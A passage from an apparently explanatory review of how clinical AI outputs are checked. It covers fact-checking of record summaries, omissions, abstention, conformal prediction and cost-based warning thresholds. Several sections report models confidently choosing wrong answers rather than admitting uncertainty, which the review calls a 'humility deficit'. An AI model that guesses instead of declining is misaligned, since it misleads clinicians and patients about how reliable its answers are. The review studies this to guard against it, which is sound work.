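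Agreeing with a majority is also easier than agreeing with one colleague. If nearly all disagreements were two against one, each clinician matched the majority label for about 94% of single claims and 92% of sentences. Those figures are slightly high because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. By this estimate, VeriFact did about as well as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

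Overall agreement mostly reflects the supported statements, which are common and easy to judge. Among Llama's claims that at least one of the three clinicians had marked "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Agreement in this group is bound to be low because it excludes every claim that all three accepted. Still, a two-to-one split gives 33% agreement, since one of the three pairs agrees, so the clinicians can rarely have been unanimous that a claim lacked support. Many flags from such a system will therefore be matters of judgement.

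A true statement can look invented if the search misses the facts that support it. The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed. Searching the patient's whole record also worked better than searching the current admission alone.

Errors in a good summary are rare, which makes a checker easy to overrate. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), an automated judge reviewed timelines that a model had built from mental health records, and only 4% of the events were wrong. A judge that approved every event would have been right 96% of the time without finding any errors. The actual judge's agreement with clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for correct events but 0.67 for errors, which is the figure that matters for a warning.

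### The Mount Sinai study of summaries in the health record

Some hospitals now have a summary tool inside the electronic health record, such as IP Insights from Epic, a large supplier of record software. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York evaluated IP Insights in an August 2026 preprint. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their results for 706 summaries from seven hospitals.

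The 12% in that headline is a share of claims, not of summaries or patients. An automated detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 claims, about 60 per summary, and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, about 7 per summary.

The rate comes from the detector alone. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and then compared it with physicians' judgements on five others. It matched the physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims and disagreed on about nine. If the same pattern held throughout, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all nine were missed errors. Five summaries are too few to narrow that range confidently.

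Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated but does not define hallucination. The 12% may therefore include both claims that the record contradicts and claims that the detector could not find in the record. A wrong date also counts the same as a wrong drug.

The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. When it regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in 38% of 385 pairs. Some of that variation may be harmless, but a clinician who has checked one version can't assume the next is safe. In a survey, 46% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

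Other published rates measure different things. *CuraView* (2026) ran its own detector on summaries by Meditron-7B, an older open medical model, and describes the result as a screening estimate because no physician reviewed the flags. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) reports how many of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination.

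| Source | Model or tool | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesil Science | Epic IP Insights | Claims flagged by a detector | 12% |
| *CuraView* | Meditron-7B | Sentences flagged by a detector | 29% |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | Summaries with at least one hallucination | 42% |

These figures are not enough to rank the tools. IP Insights summaries average seven flags each, so most probably contain at least one flagged claim. IP Insights could therefore look worse than GPT-4 if the researchers counted the summaries with any flagged claim.

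### Checking answers against guidelines and research

When a doctor asks a general question, the patient's record may not contain the answer, so the software searches medical sources instead. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits an answer into claims and retrieves seven passages to test each one. If a claim fails, a model rewrites it and the system tests it again, for up to three rounds. The system then rewrites the full answer with the corrected claims. This reduces the number of warnings, but if the system wrongly rejects a correct claim, it can replace that claim with a wrong one.

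Another approach is to make the model quote its source word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested 14 models this way on 222 invented clinical queries that four guidelines could answer. An ordinary program can confirm that the quotation appears in the guideline, without relying on a model's judgement. A language model is needed only to decide whether the quotation supports the claim. This still has to be checked, because a model can cite a genuine sentence about adult doses for a claim about children.

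People also find it difficult to judge whether evidence supports a statement. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models assessed 100 answers about biomedical claims. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, and agreement among the four was low on every measure. One of the models rarely reached the same verdict as either student. A hospital that changed only the judging model could therefore get quite different warnings.

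### Products that show the evidence

Linked evidence is the simplest form of checking for a clinician to use. Each sentence in an AI-written note links to the passage in the patient record or visit recording that the software drew on. The clinician opens the link and decides whether the passage supports the sentence. This makes checking quicker, but it doesn't warn the clinician of errors, since wrong sentences can also have links.

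The benefit depends on how often people check the output. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, estimated that they checked 70% of its output line by line before adding it to the record. Those who trusted the output more checked less of it. Almost two-thirds had come across at least one clinically relevant error.

An automated check can cover every sentence. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models used as judges, describes one that scored a summary in 22 seconds, while a physician took about 10 minutes. The software can then highlight only the doubtful phrases, but this helps only if clinicians verify them.

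MDCalc, best known for its online medical calculators, launched CrossCover in November 2026 to check answers from other companies' AI tools. According to Yesil (2026), in *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI*, the software sits between the clinician and the AI tool and removes identifying patient details from each question. A feature called CrossCheck then compares the answer with established medical evidence. Yesil describes what the product should do but gives no figures for how many errors CrossCheck finds or how often it flags a good answer, and notes that it can only be as good as the medical databases behind it.

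Some companies restrict the sources their models use. Wolters Kluwer promises that *UpToDate Expert AI* grounds its answers only in the content of UpToDate, the company's medical reference work. But in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports that specialist tools, including UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, did worse than general models on three sets of clinical questions. Researchers at NYU Langone Health ran this independent test and published it in June 2026.

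### Omissions

Suppose Mrs Lee's doctors also stopped her blood thinner after a nosebleed, and the summary leaves that out. The record still supports every claim in the summary about her treatment, so the check flags nothing. Her family doctor might then renew the prescription.

In several studies, omissions are at least as common as made-up content. Kornblith found that 47% of GPT-4's emergency summaries left out relevant information and 42% contained hallucinations. For a Stanford pilot of discharge summaries drafted overnight, the medical reference service epocrates reports rates of 25% for missing information, 20% for factual mistakes and only 2% for made-up content. A checker that read the same notes at the same time would also have missed many of the omitted items, because they were events that happened after the model wrote the draft or test results stored outside the clinical notes.

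To find omissions, the software has to check whether each important fact in the record appears in the summary. Deciding which facts are important is hard, because a good summary leaves out most of the record. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians list the key facts for each patient and several models vote on whether the summary includes them. The vote closely matched that of a seven-physician panel (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81). The method suits testing better than daily use, because listing every key fact is already much of the work of writing the summary.

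A fixed checklist avoids that work. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) applies the same 46 questions to every discharge summary. On 50 summaries, the best of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached only moderate agreement with a clinician (a kappa of about 0.50), and the newer GPT-5.4 reached 0.42. A general checklist can also miss a fact that matters for just one patient, such as Mrs Lee's nosebleed.

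*OmitEHR* (2026) tries to detect omissions without a list from a clinician. Two internal medicine doctors labelled 300 sentences and agreed on 81% of them, while GPT-5-mini agreed with each doctor on about 70%. But in the 58 cases where both doctors disagreed with the model, an adjudicator sided with the model in 26.

### Errors in the record and facts that nobody wrote down

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. Chung and colleagues point out that doctors paste old text into new notes, and that a mistake can remain in an early note after someone has corrected it in a later one. VeriFact can then retrieve the early note and use it to support a false claim.

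AI-written notes add another source of such errors. If a model invents a diagnosis in Monday's progress note and no one removes it, Friday's discharge summary can repeat the diagnosis and pass the check. A separate Mount Sinai study tested something similar by planting one false recommendation in each of a set of real discharge summaries. One altered summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and a check against that summary would mark the advice as supported. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports that language models frequently repeated such advice, and HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) gives the rate as 47%.

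The record is also incomplete. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a comparison of discharge narratives for 100 hospital stays. Doctors' narratives were as likely as a model's to contain apparent hallucinations. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have known things that weren't in the notes, although faulty memory could also explain it. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) says that a statement with no identified support may be a reasonable inference or rest on a document the system never received.

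A label such as "not found in the notes searched" is more accurate than "false", because the record may be incomplete. For a patient new to the hospital, much of a correct history could be labeled this way, and the warnings would then reflect gaps in the record more than errors by the model.

### When the checker makes the same mistake as the writer

In the 2025 VeriFact tests, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, with different instructions for each task. Using the same model throughout can hide errors. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). A model that picks the wrong meaning when it writes a summary may pick it again when it judges the claim, and find the claim supported.

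The August 2026 dataset also includes verdicts from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, so researchers can now test how much the choice of judge matters. Using a different company's model should remove some shared errors but not all, because developers train their models on much of the same text. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, a second model agreed with 88% of the system's decisions about whether the evidence supported a fact. The paper warns that agreement between models cannot replace validation by clinicians, because both models may have misread the note in the same way.

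## Letting the model decline to answer

When neither the model's confidence nor a check against outside sources gives good reason to trust an answer, the software can withhold it, which is called abstention. One way to do this is to let the model always produce an answer and have separate software hide it if the confidence signal falls below a cut-off. The other is to train or instruct the model itself to write "I don't know" or ask for more information.

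A hospital can adjust the uncertainty cut-off for withholding an answer without changing the model, and can count the errors that get through at each setting. It has less control over a model's trained tendency to decline, which depends mostly on the developer and can change with the next version. The hospital can still rewrite the prompt, but the effect of new wording is hard to predict.

### Coverage and selective risk

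Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, define both from an uncertainty score U, which is higher for more doubtful answers. The system answers only when U is at or below a cut-off t, so

coverage(t) = P(U ≤ t)

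selective risk(t) = P(answer is wrong | U ≤ t)

The model in the earlier calibration example answered 100 questions, got 70 right and stated a confidence of 98%, 94% or 90%. Three possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers shown | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 |
| Answer at 94% or above | 80 | 14 | 18% | 4 |
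| Answer at 98% or above | 50 | 2 | 4% | 22 |

Declining the 20 least confident answers removes 16 errors and loses four right answers. Declining the next 30 removes 12 more errors but loses 18 right answers. The model's poor calibration does no harm here, because the rule uses only the ranking of answers by confidence. If the signal had ranked them at random, selective risk would have stayed near 30% no matter how many questions the system declined.

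The 4% error rate comes from only two errors in 50 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%, the one-sided 95% upper limit. Dong and Shinnou's method compares this limit, rather than the observed rate, with the hospital's target, and picks the most permissive cut-off that passes. Trying several cut-offs makes it more likely that one will look good by luck, so the method applies a stricter limit to each. With three candidates, the limit for the 98% rule rises to about 15%. A hospital that wanted at most 10% of answers to be wrong would have to label more answers first. With 500 answers and the same 4% error rate, the limit would be about 6%.

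### Split conformal prediction

Software can also return a short list of answers. Split conformal prediction chooses the list so that it contains the right answer with a probability set in advance, such as 90%. The permitted failure rate, here 10%, is called α.

1. Collect n calibration questions with known right answers. Give each question a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
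2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off. The brackets mean "round up". With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new question, calculate 1 − p for every possible answer and return all the answers at or below the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.88, the software returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.12. For the woman who became breathless after a hip replacement, the model might give pulmonary embolism 0.70, pneumonia 0.20, heart attack 0.06 and a collapsed lung 0.04. The list would then contain pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. The software could show both, or abstain whenever the list has more than one entry.

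The guarantee depends on how the new question's score, calculated for its right answer, ranks alongside the 99 calibration scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which is exactly when the right answer is on the list. The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new question as well as the n calibration questions. With fewer than nine calibration questions and α = 0.1, the rank is larger than n, so the software would have to return every answer.

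The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the lists have to be longer, which is why researchers use list length as a measure of uncertainty.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 90% applies to all the lists together, so a clinician who sees only the single-answer lists may face a higher error rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 lists have one entry, which is right in 50 cases, and the other 40 lists are longer and all contain the right answer. Then 90% of the lists contain the right answer, but 17% of the single answers are wrong. A hospital that plans to show one answer or none should therefore control selective risk directly, as Dong and Shinnou do.

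The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose one patient in ten is pregnant. If the lists contain the right answer for 63% of pregnant patients and 93% of the others, the overall rate is still 90%. Calibrating separately for pregnant patients would fix this, provided the hospital had enough labelled questions about them. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so the true success rate of any one cut-off can differ from 90%. With 99 calibration questions, it is typically within about 3 percentage points.

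The counting argument may fail at a new hospital because it assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. The new hospital may have sicker patients, shorter notes or doctors who phrase their questions differently. If its scores tend to be higher as a result, more than 10% of them will exceed the cut-off. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that the guarantee can degrade sharply when topics or prompting styles change. Methods that correct for such a shift require knowing how the two sets of questions differ, which is hard to tell from text.

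They also describe a limit for free-text answers, where the software can only list answers the model has already produced. If none of ten sampled answers is right, no cut-off can put the right answer on the list. If this happens for 15% of the calibration questions, the hospital cannot promise that 90% of lists will contain the right answer, however long the lists are.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

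Researchers test whether models decline when they should by making exam questions unanswerable. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) presents MedAbstain, a benchmark of about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from US licensing exams and half from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one most needed to answer correctly and rewrote the question without it. Each question appeared in four versions, with or without that fact and with or without an option to abstain.

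The researchers tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and measured uncertainty by the length of conformal lists. Deleting the decisive clue made the lists only slightly longer, so most models were almost as sure without it. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists much more, though part of that increase may occur simply because the new option can itself be included in the list.

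Annotators then reviewed a sample of 50 questions answered by Qwen models. They judged that an expert would have abstained on 38 of the 49 altered questions they labelled. The models answered 33 of those 38 and abstained on two of the other 11. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped, and switching on Qwen's built-in reasoning mode made abstention slightly less common. The models may have abstained so rarely partly because they were told in the prompt that one option was correct and asked to do their best to pick it.

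In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to each question with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and left the clues in place. They ran 17 models on three sets of questions. The hardest set came from JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of complex real cases that ask the reader what to do next. On these cases GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, abstained just over 50% of the time when the option was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it chose a wrong answer.

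Some of that drop may reflect a literal reading of the options. "None of the Above" was true, while "I don't know" was arguably false for a model that had ruled out every other option. But such a model would have had no reason to choose a wrong answer, and GPT-5.2 chose one in three-quarters of the "I don't know" cases. A similar test of GPT-5 by Tahermazandarani and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

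Guo and colleagues also offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, instructing the models to choose the first if they could rule out every answer and the second if they were not sure. Averaged over the 17 models, 5% to 9% of choices were "I don't know" and 52% to 71% were wrong answers, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 used "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. For several models, adding the option increased the number of wrong answers. Its effect on GPT-5.2 varied with the question set and with whether the model reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, adding the option raised wrong answers by 7 percentage points on licensing exam questions and lowered them by 6 on the JAMA cases. When the model answered directly, wrong answers fell by 2 points on the licensing questions and rose by 3 on the JAMA cases.

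Larger models were more accurate, but their ability to abstain did not improve as much, so the gap between the two widened with size. Guo and colleagues call this gap the humility deficit and attribute it to training on human ratings, which rewards answers that seem helpful. They did not test that explanation, and the results would fit equally well with Kalai and colleagues' explanation that benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

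These tests show how much the wording a model is given affects how often it declines. A hospital should test the exact wording it plans to use, and include answerable questions, because a model that declined every question would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones.

### Unanimous wrong answers

A rule that makes a model abstain when its repeated answers disagree cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured this problem and tried to reduce it in *Unanimously Wrong*. They used an existing system that prompts a model for eight answers. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence and prompts the model again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 licensing exam questions (59% of the total), and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. On MedXpertQA,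 a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The ProbeGuard method applies two further checks to unanimous answers. It compares the eight explanations, on the theory that they will agree if the answer is based on real knowledge and differ if it is a shared mistake. It also has the model write searches for evidence against the agreed answer, adds the retrieved documents to the prompt and asks for eight new answers.

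When the prompt included the opposing evidence, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of the wrong cases and 3% to 6% of the right ones, depending on the question set. The content of the documents seems to have caused the change. On the licensing questions, an instruction to argue the other side changed no majority answers by itself, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones. Still, roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change when the model saw the opposing evidence.

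Wang, Wang and Yang then set a cut-off meant to keep errors at or below 15%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous licensing questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% if it had answered them all. Withholding almost half of the answers therefore cut the error rate by about a third. The error rate without abstention was already below the 15% target. With more calibration questions, the method could meet a 10% target, but it then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions.

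The study also includes a case where calibration failed to transfer. When the researchers combined calibration questions from two exam collections, the method gave no acceptable cut-off at any target they tried, because unanimous answers were wrong more often in one collection than in the other. A hospital group that pooled questions from several sites could have the same problem. The three models tested were all small, and larger ones may make fewer shared mistakes.

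### Current differences in guessing

The newest models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions in six fields. It calculates a "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figures for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

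| Model | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

At the end of October, Google was offering Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

A model that guesses less often can still give less trustworthy answers. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, while another gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 30% of the rest. Both give 18 wrong answers, but the first answers 88 questions and the second only 58. The share of answers that are wrong, or selective risk, is therefore 20% for the first model and 31% for the second.

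Health is only one of the six fields, and the test measures recall of facts, so it cannot show whether a model would decline to answer because a patient's kidney function is missing from the notes. A hospital could use the figures to choose which models to test on its own questions.

### What the clinician receives instead of an answer

When the system declines, the clinician still has a patient to treat. What appears on the screen affects how quickly they can move on. For the woman with sudden breathlessness, the software could respond in four ways:

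| Response | Example | Helps when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The answer box stays empty | The answer was optional | Looks like a fault, or like approval |
| A reason | "Five of eight answers said pulmonary embolism and three said pneumonia" | The clinician can weigh the alternatives | Takes time to read and may not suggest a next step |
| A request | "Oxygen saturation and leg examination are not recorded" | A missing finding would settle the question | No use if the model lacks the knowledge |
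| A referral | "Discuss with the on-call respiratory doctor" | Someone with the expertise is available | Adds to that person's work and causes delay |

Silence is the riskiest choice in software that comments on prescriptions, because the clinician can't tell whether the software found no problem or could not reach a conclusion. Automation bias makes clinicians more likely to assume there is no problem. Even a short "not checked" message would remove the ambiguity.

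When a model declines to answer, the reason given is more reliable if it comes from the rule that triggered the abstention. For example, a count of conflicting answers records what happened, whereas an explanation the model writes afterwards may be invented.

When a question is missing a clue, as in the situation MedAbstain simulates, the best reply is to ask for the clue. The method by Ren and colleagues lists expected symptoms that nobody has mentioned, so it could supply the wording of the request. But software that asks for every unrecorded finding would soon become a nuisance, so it should request only those that could change the answer.

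A tool for patients can refer a question to a doctor, but when the user is a doctor, they are often the person who would receive the referral, so the message has to name someone else or provide new information. Wang, Wang and Yang propose sending the clinician the opposing documents and a record of the disagreement, but they have not yet tested whether clinicians find these useful. The software should also trigger referrals by rule, because models in CLEAR chose "I need assistance" less often than any other option, and a system that relied on the model to choose it would seldom refer a case.

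### Declining in urgent care

Abstention does little harm when the clinician has time to look up the answer. If each declined question takes three minutes to resolve, the 50 questions declined under the strictest rule in the earlier example take 150 minutes, including 66 minutes on questions the model had answered correctly. Declining them also keeps 28 wrong answers from clinicians. That may be worthwhile in an outpatient clinic, where a wrong answer could lead to months of unsuitable treatment. During a resuscitation, a three-minute delay could do more harm than some of those errors.

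The checks take time. ProbeGuard's challenge to a unanimous answer took a median of 114 seconds, on top of 72 seconds to produce the answer. The ten GPT-5 answers in the ultrasound study took almost 16 minutes when run one after another. A doctor who waits that long only for the system to decline is worse off than one who never asked. In urgent care, the software needs a time limit, after which it reports that it has no answer. For standard emergency doses, a fixed protocol is a better source, since it does not depend on a model's confidence.

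MedAbstain, CLEAR and *Unanimously Wrong* all used exam-style questions with no patient waiting, so they cannot show how much harm a delay would cause. That harm depends partly on what the clinician would do without the tool. If the model declines to answer, an experienced emergency doctor may lose a few seconds, while a junior doctor alone at night may have no one else to ask.

A system can sometimes withhold a diagnosis and still help with the next step. Pulmonary embolism and pneumonia, the two entries on the conformal list for the breathless woman, both call for an oxygen measurement and chest imaging. The software could recommend those without choosing between the diagnoses. But the list left out heart attack, because the model gave it a probability of only 6%. An emergency doctor would still want to rule out a heart attack, and the conformal cut-off does not depend on how dangerous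 a missed diagnosis would be.

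## Setting the warning threshold when errors have unequal costs

An emergency doctor would act on a 6% chance of a heart attack but ignore a 6% chance that a summary misspells the patient's street. Whether a warning is worth showing depends on how much harm the error would cause, how much harm or wasted time a needless warning would cause, and how likely the clinician is to act on the warning.

### Deriving the threshold

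Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p. A false alarm causes a loss C, mostly of the clinician's time, and an unprevented error causes a loss L. When a warning is correct, the clinician heeds it and prevents the error with probability h.

If the software gives no warning, the expected loss is the probability of an error times the harm the error would cause. If it gives a warning, there is still a loss when the answer is right and the warning wastes time, or when the answer is wrong and the clinician ignores the warning.

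cost of silence = pL

cost of warning = (1 − p)C + p(1 − h)L

Warning is cheaper when (1 − p)C < phL, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + hL)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and an unprevented error does 50, and clinicians heed every correct warning, the warning threshold is an error probability of 1/51, or about 2%. If they heed only one in five correct warnings, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%, because each warning prevents less harm on average.

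Treatment thresholds behave the same way. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) show this in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* with a drug that prevents heart attacks. They count the drug's serious side effect, which occurs in 1% of patients, as being as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk of at least 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%.

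The formula leaves out the time spent on a correct warning. If every warning costs C, the condition becomes p > C/(hL), and the two thresholds are 2% and 10%. This omission matters little when errors cost far more than false alarms.

Poor calibration does more harm. In the earlier calibration example, a 9% threshold catches 28 of the 30 errors with the corrected scores but only 16 with the raw scores. Very low thresholds are also hard to verify. If reviewers find 4 errors in 200 answers, the true error rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%.

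### Chow's rejection rule

Chow published the classic rule for declining to answer in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, a wrong answer costs L, and abstaining costs R, the system should abstain when pL > R, or p > R/L. With R = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is again 2%.

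Chow's rule has no h because it withholds the answer, so the answer cannot mislead the clinician. But the clinician may still make a mistake without it, so *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the clinician's error rate, multiplied by the cost of an error, to the cost of review. If a review costs 1, an error costs 50, and the clinician working alone would be wrong 5% of the time, withholding the answer costs 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, and the threshold rises from 2% to 7%.

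The rule also depends on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single cut-off no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate cut-offs for different classes.

A hospital might prefer to set a maximum error rate, as in Dong and Shinnou's method, rather than decide how heavily to weigh errors against abstentions. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy is still to answer when the expected loss is below some cut-off and abstain when it is above. Setting a maximum error rate therefore implicitly sets that weighting.

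### Base rates and the value of a warning

The earlier example signal flags 80% of wrong answers (80% sensitivity) and 10% of right ones (90% specificity). When 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it gave 135 warnings, of which 40 (30%) were correct. When only 10 were wrong, it gave 107 warnings, of which 8 (7%) were correct. Odds make this calculation quick. The signal is eight times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, so a warning multiplies the odds of an error by eight. The odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19 with 50 errors, and from 1:99 to 8:99 with 10.

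The warnings as a whole have a net benefit if their positive predictive value exceeds C/(C + hL). A value of 30% is well above both the 2% and 9% thresholds, while 7% is above only the 2% threshold. If clinicians heed one in five correct warnings, this signal no longer has a net benefit once the model makes fewer than about 12 errors per 1,000 answers.

A stricter cut-off might make the warnings usable. Suppose it catches only 6 of the 10 errors but raises specificity to 97%. There would then be about 30 false alarms instead of 99, and 17% of the warnings would be correct.

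### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts correct warnings and false alarms on one scale. For a threshold t and n answers,

net benefit = correct warnings / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last term works like an exchange rate between false alarms and correct warnings. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and so has to convert one currency into the other to calculate the profit. Here t/(1 − t) equals C/(hL), so at a threshold of 1/11, ten false alarms cancel one correct warning.

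The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 answers. Warning on nothing always scores 0.

| Wrong answers | Threshold | Signal | Warn on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% (every correct warning heeded) | 38.1 | 31.0 |
| 50 | 9% (one in five heeded) | 30.5 | −45.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 6.0 | −9.8 |
| 10 | 9% | −1.9 | −89.0 |

The first score, 38.1, is equivalent to 38.1 correct warnings with no false alarms. In the last row, the signal does slightly worse than no warnings. The figures for warning on every answer overstate the benefit, since clinicians would soon stop reading a warning that always appeared.

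A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. With 50 errors, the signal has a higher net benefit than warning on every answer or on none at thresholds between about 1.2% and 30%. The lower limit is the error rate among unflagged answers (10 in 865), so at thresholds below it those answers warrant a warning too. The upper limit is the positive predictive value, which is the error rate among flagged answers, so no answer warrants a warning at thresholds above it.

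Sensitivity and specificity alone cannot settle whether a test is worth using. In an example from Vickers and colleagues' 2016 paper, 25 of 100 men with a raised prostate test have aggressive cancer. A new blood marker would send 72 of the men for biopsy and find 22 of the cancers, sparing 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but missing three cancers. For a doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer, the marker's net benefit is 16.4 per 100 men, compared with 16.7 for a biopsy in everyone. The marker does better only for doctors who require a cancer risk above about 11% before doing a biopsy.

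### Severity tiers

With a single threshold, a possible fatal dosing error and a possible clumsy sentence trigger a warning at the same level of uncertainty. The penalties below are invented, and the penalty for a false alarm is again 1.

| Possible error | Cost if unprevented | Threshold, all heeded | Threshold, one in five heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal overdose | 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Missed follow-up test | 50 | 2% | 9% |
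| Clumsy sentence | 0.5 | 67% | 91% |

If all three shared the 9% threshold, the software would flag a 10% chance of a clumsy sentence but not a 5% chance of a fatal overdose.

The software can sort statements into tiers by how much harm they would cause if wrong, before anyone knows whether they are. Doses, allergies and instructions to stop a drug might go in the top tier, and follow-up plans in the middle. Matters of style probably need no warning. When a statement could be wrong in several ways, the software should add up the preventable harm, Σ pₖhLₖ, and compare it with the expected harm from a false alarm. If a sentence has a 10% chance of clumsy wording and a 1% chance of an overdose, the overdose accounts for nearly all of the preventable harm.

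The threshold may also depend on what the model concluded. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, shows that a single cut-off is not enough when errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. If wrongly ruling out pulmonary embolism costs 100 and wrongly diagnosing it costs 10, the thresholds are about 1% and 9%, assuming clinicians heed every correct warning. An answer with a 5% chance of error then needs a warning if it is "no embolism" but not if it is "embolism".

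*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 test questions its own penalty, L, for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and a needless refusal loses 2, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1), which is 50% when L is 5 and 94% when L is 50. Weighting the errors changes which models look best. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73. It avoided more of the heavily penalized errors and more often refused the unanswerable questions, which made up half the test.

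For the top tier, reviewers would need about 3,000 labelled examples without a single error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. Few hospitals will have them, so a confidence signal is a poor safeguard against fatal doses. A fixed dose-range rule, of the kind used in older decision support, can instead check every dose regardless of the model's confidence.

### Stating the costs in the prompt

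A developer might try writing the cost ratio into the prompt and leaving the decision to the model. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, using four open models from 2024 and the records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes. The prompt stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, in three wordings and with ratios of up to 20 to 1. A higher cost for missed cases should push the model towards "high risk", and a higher cost for false alarms towards "low risk".

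Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording moved in both directions as they should. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed the main test with paraphrased wording. The models' internal activations contained the cost information, so the failures came from how the models used it.

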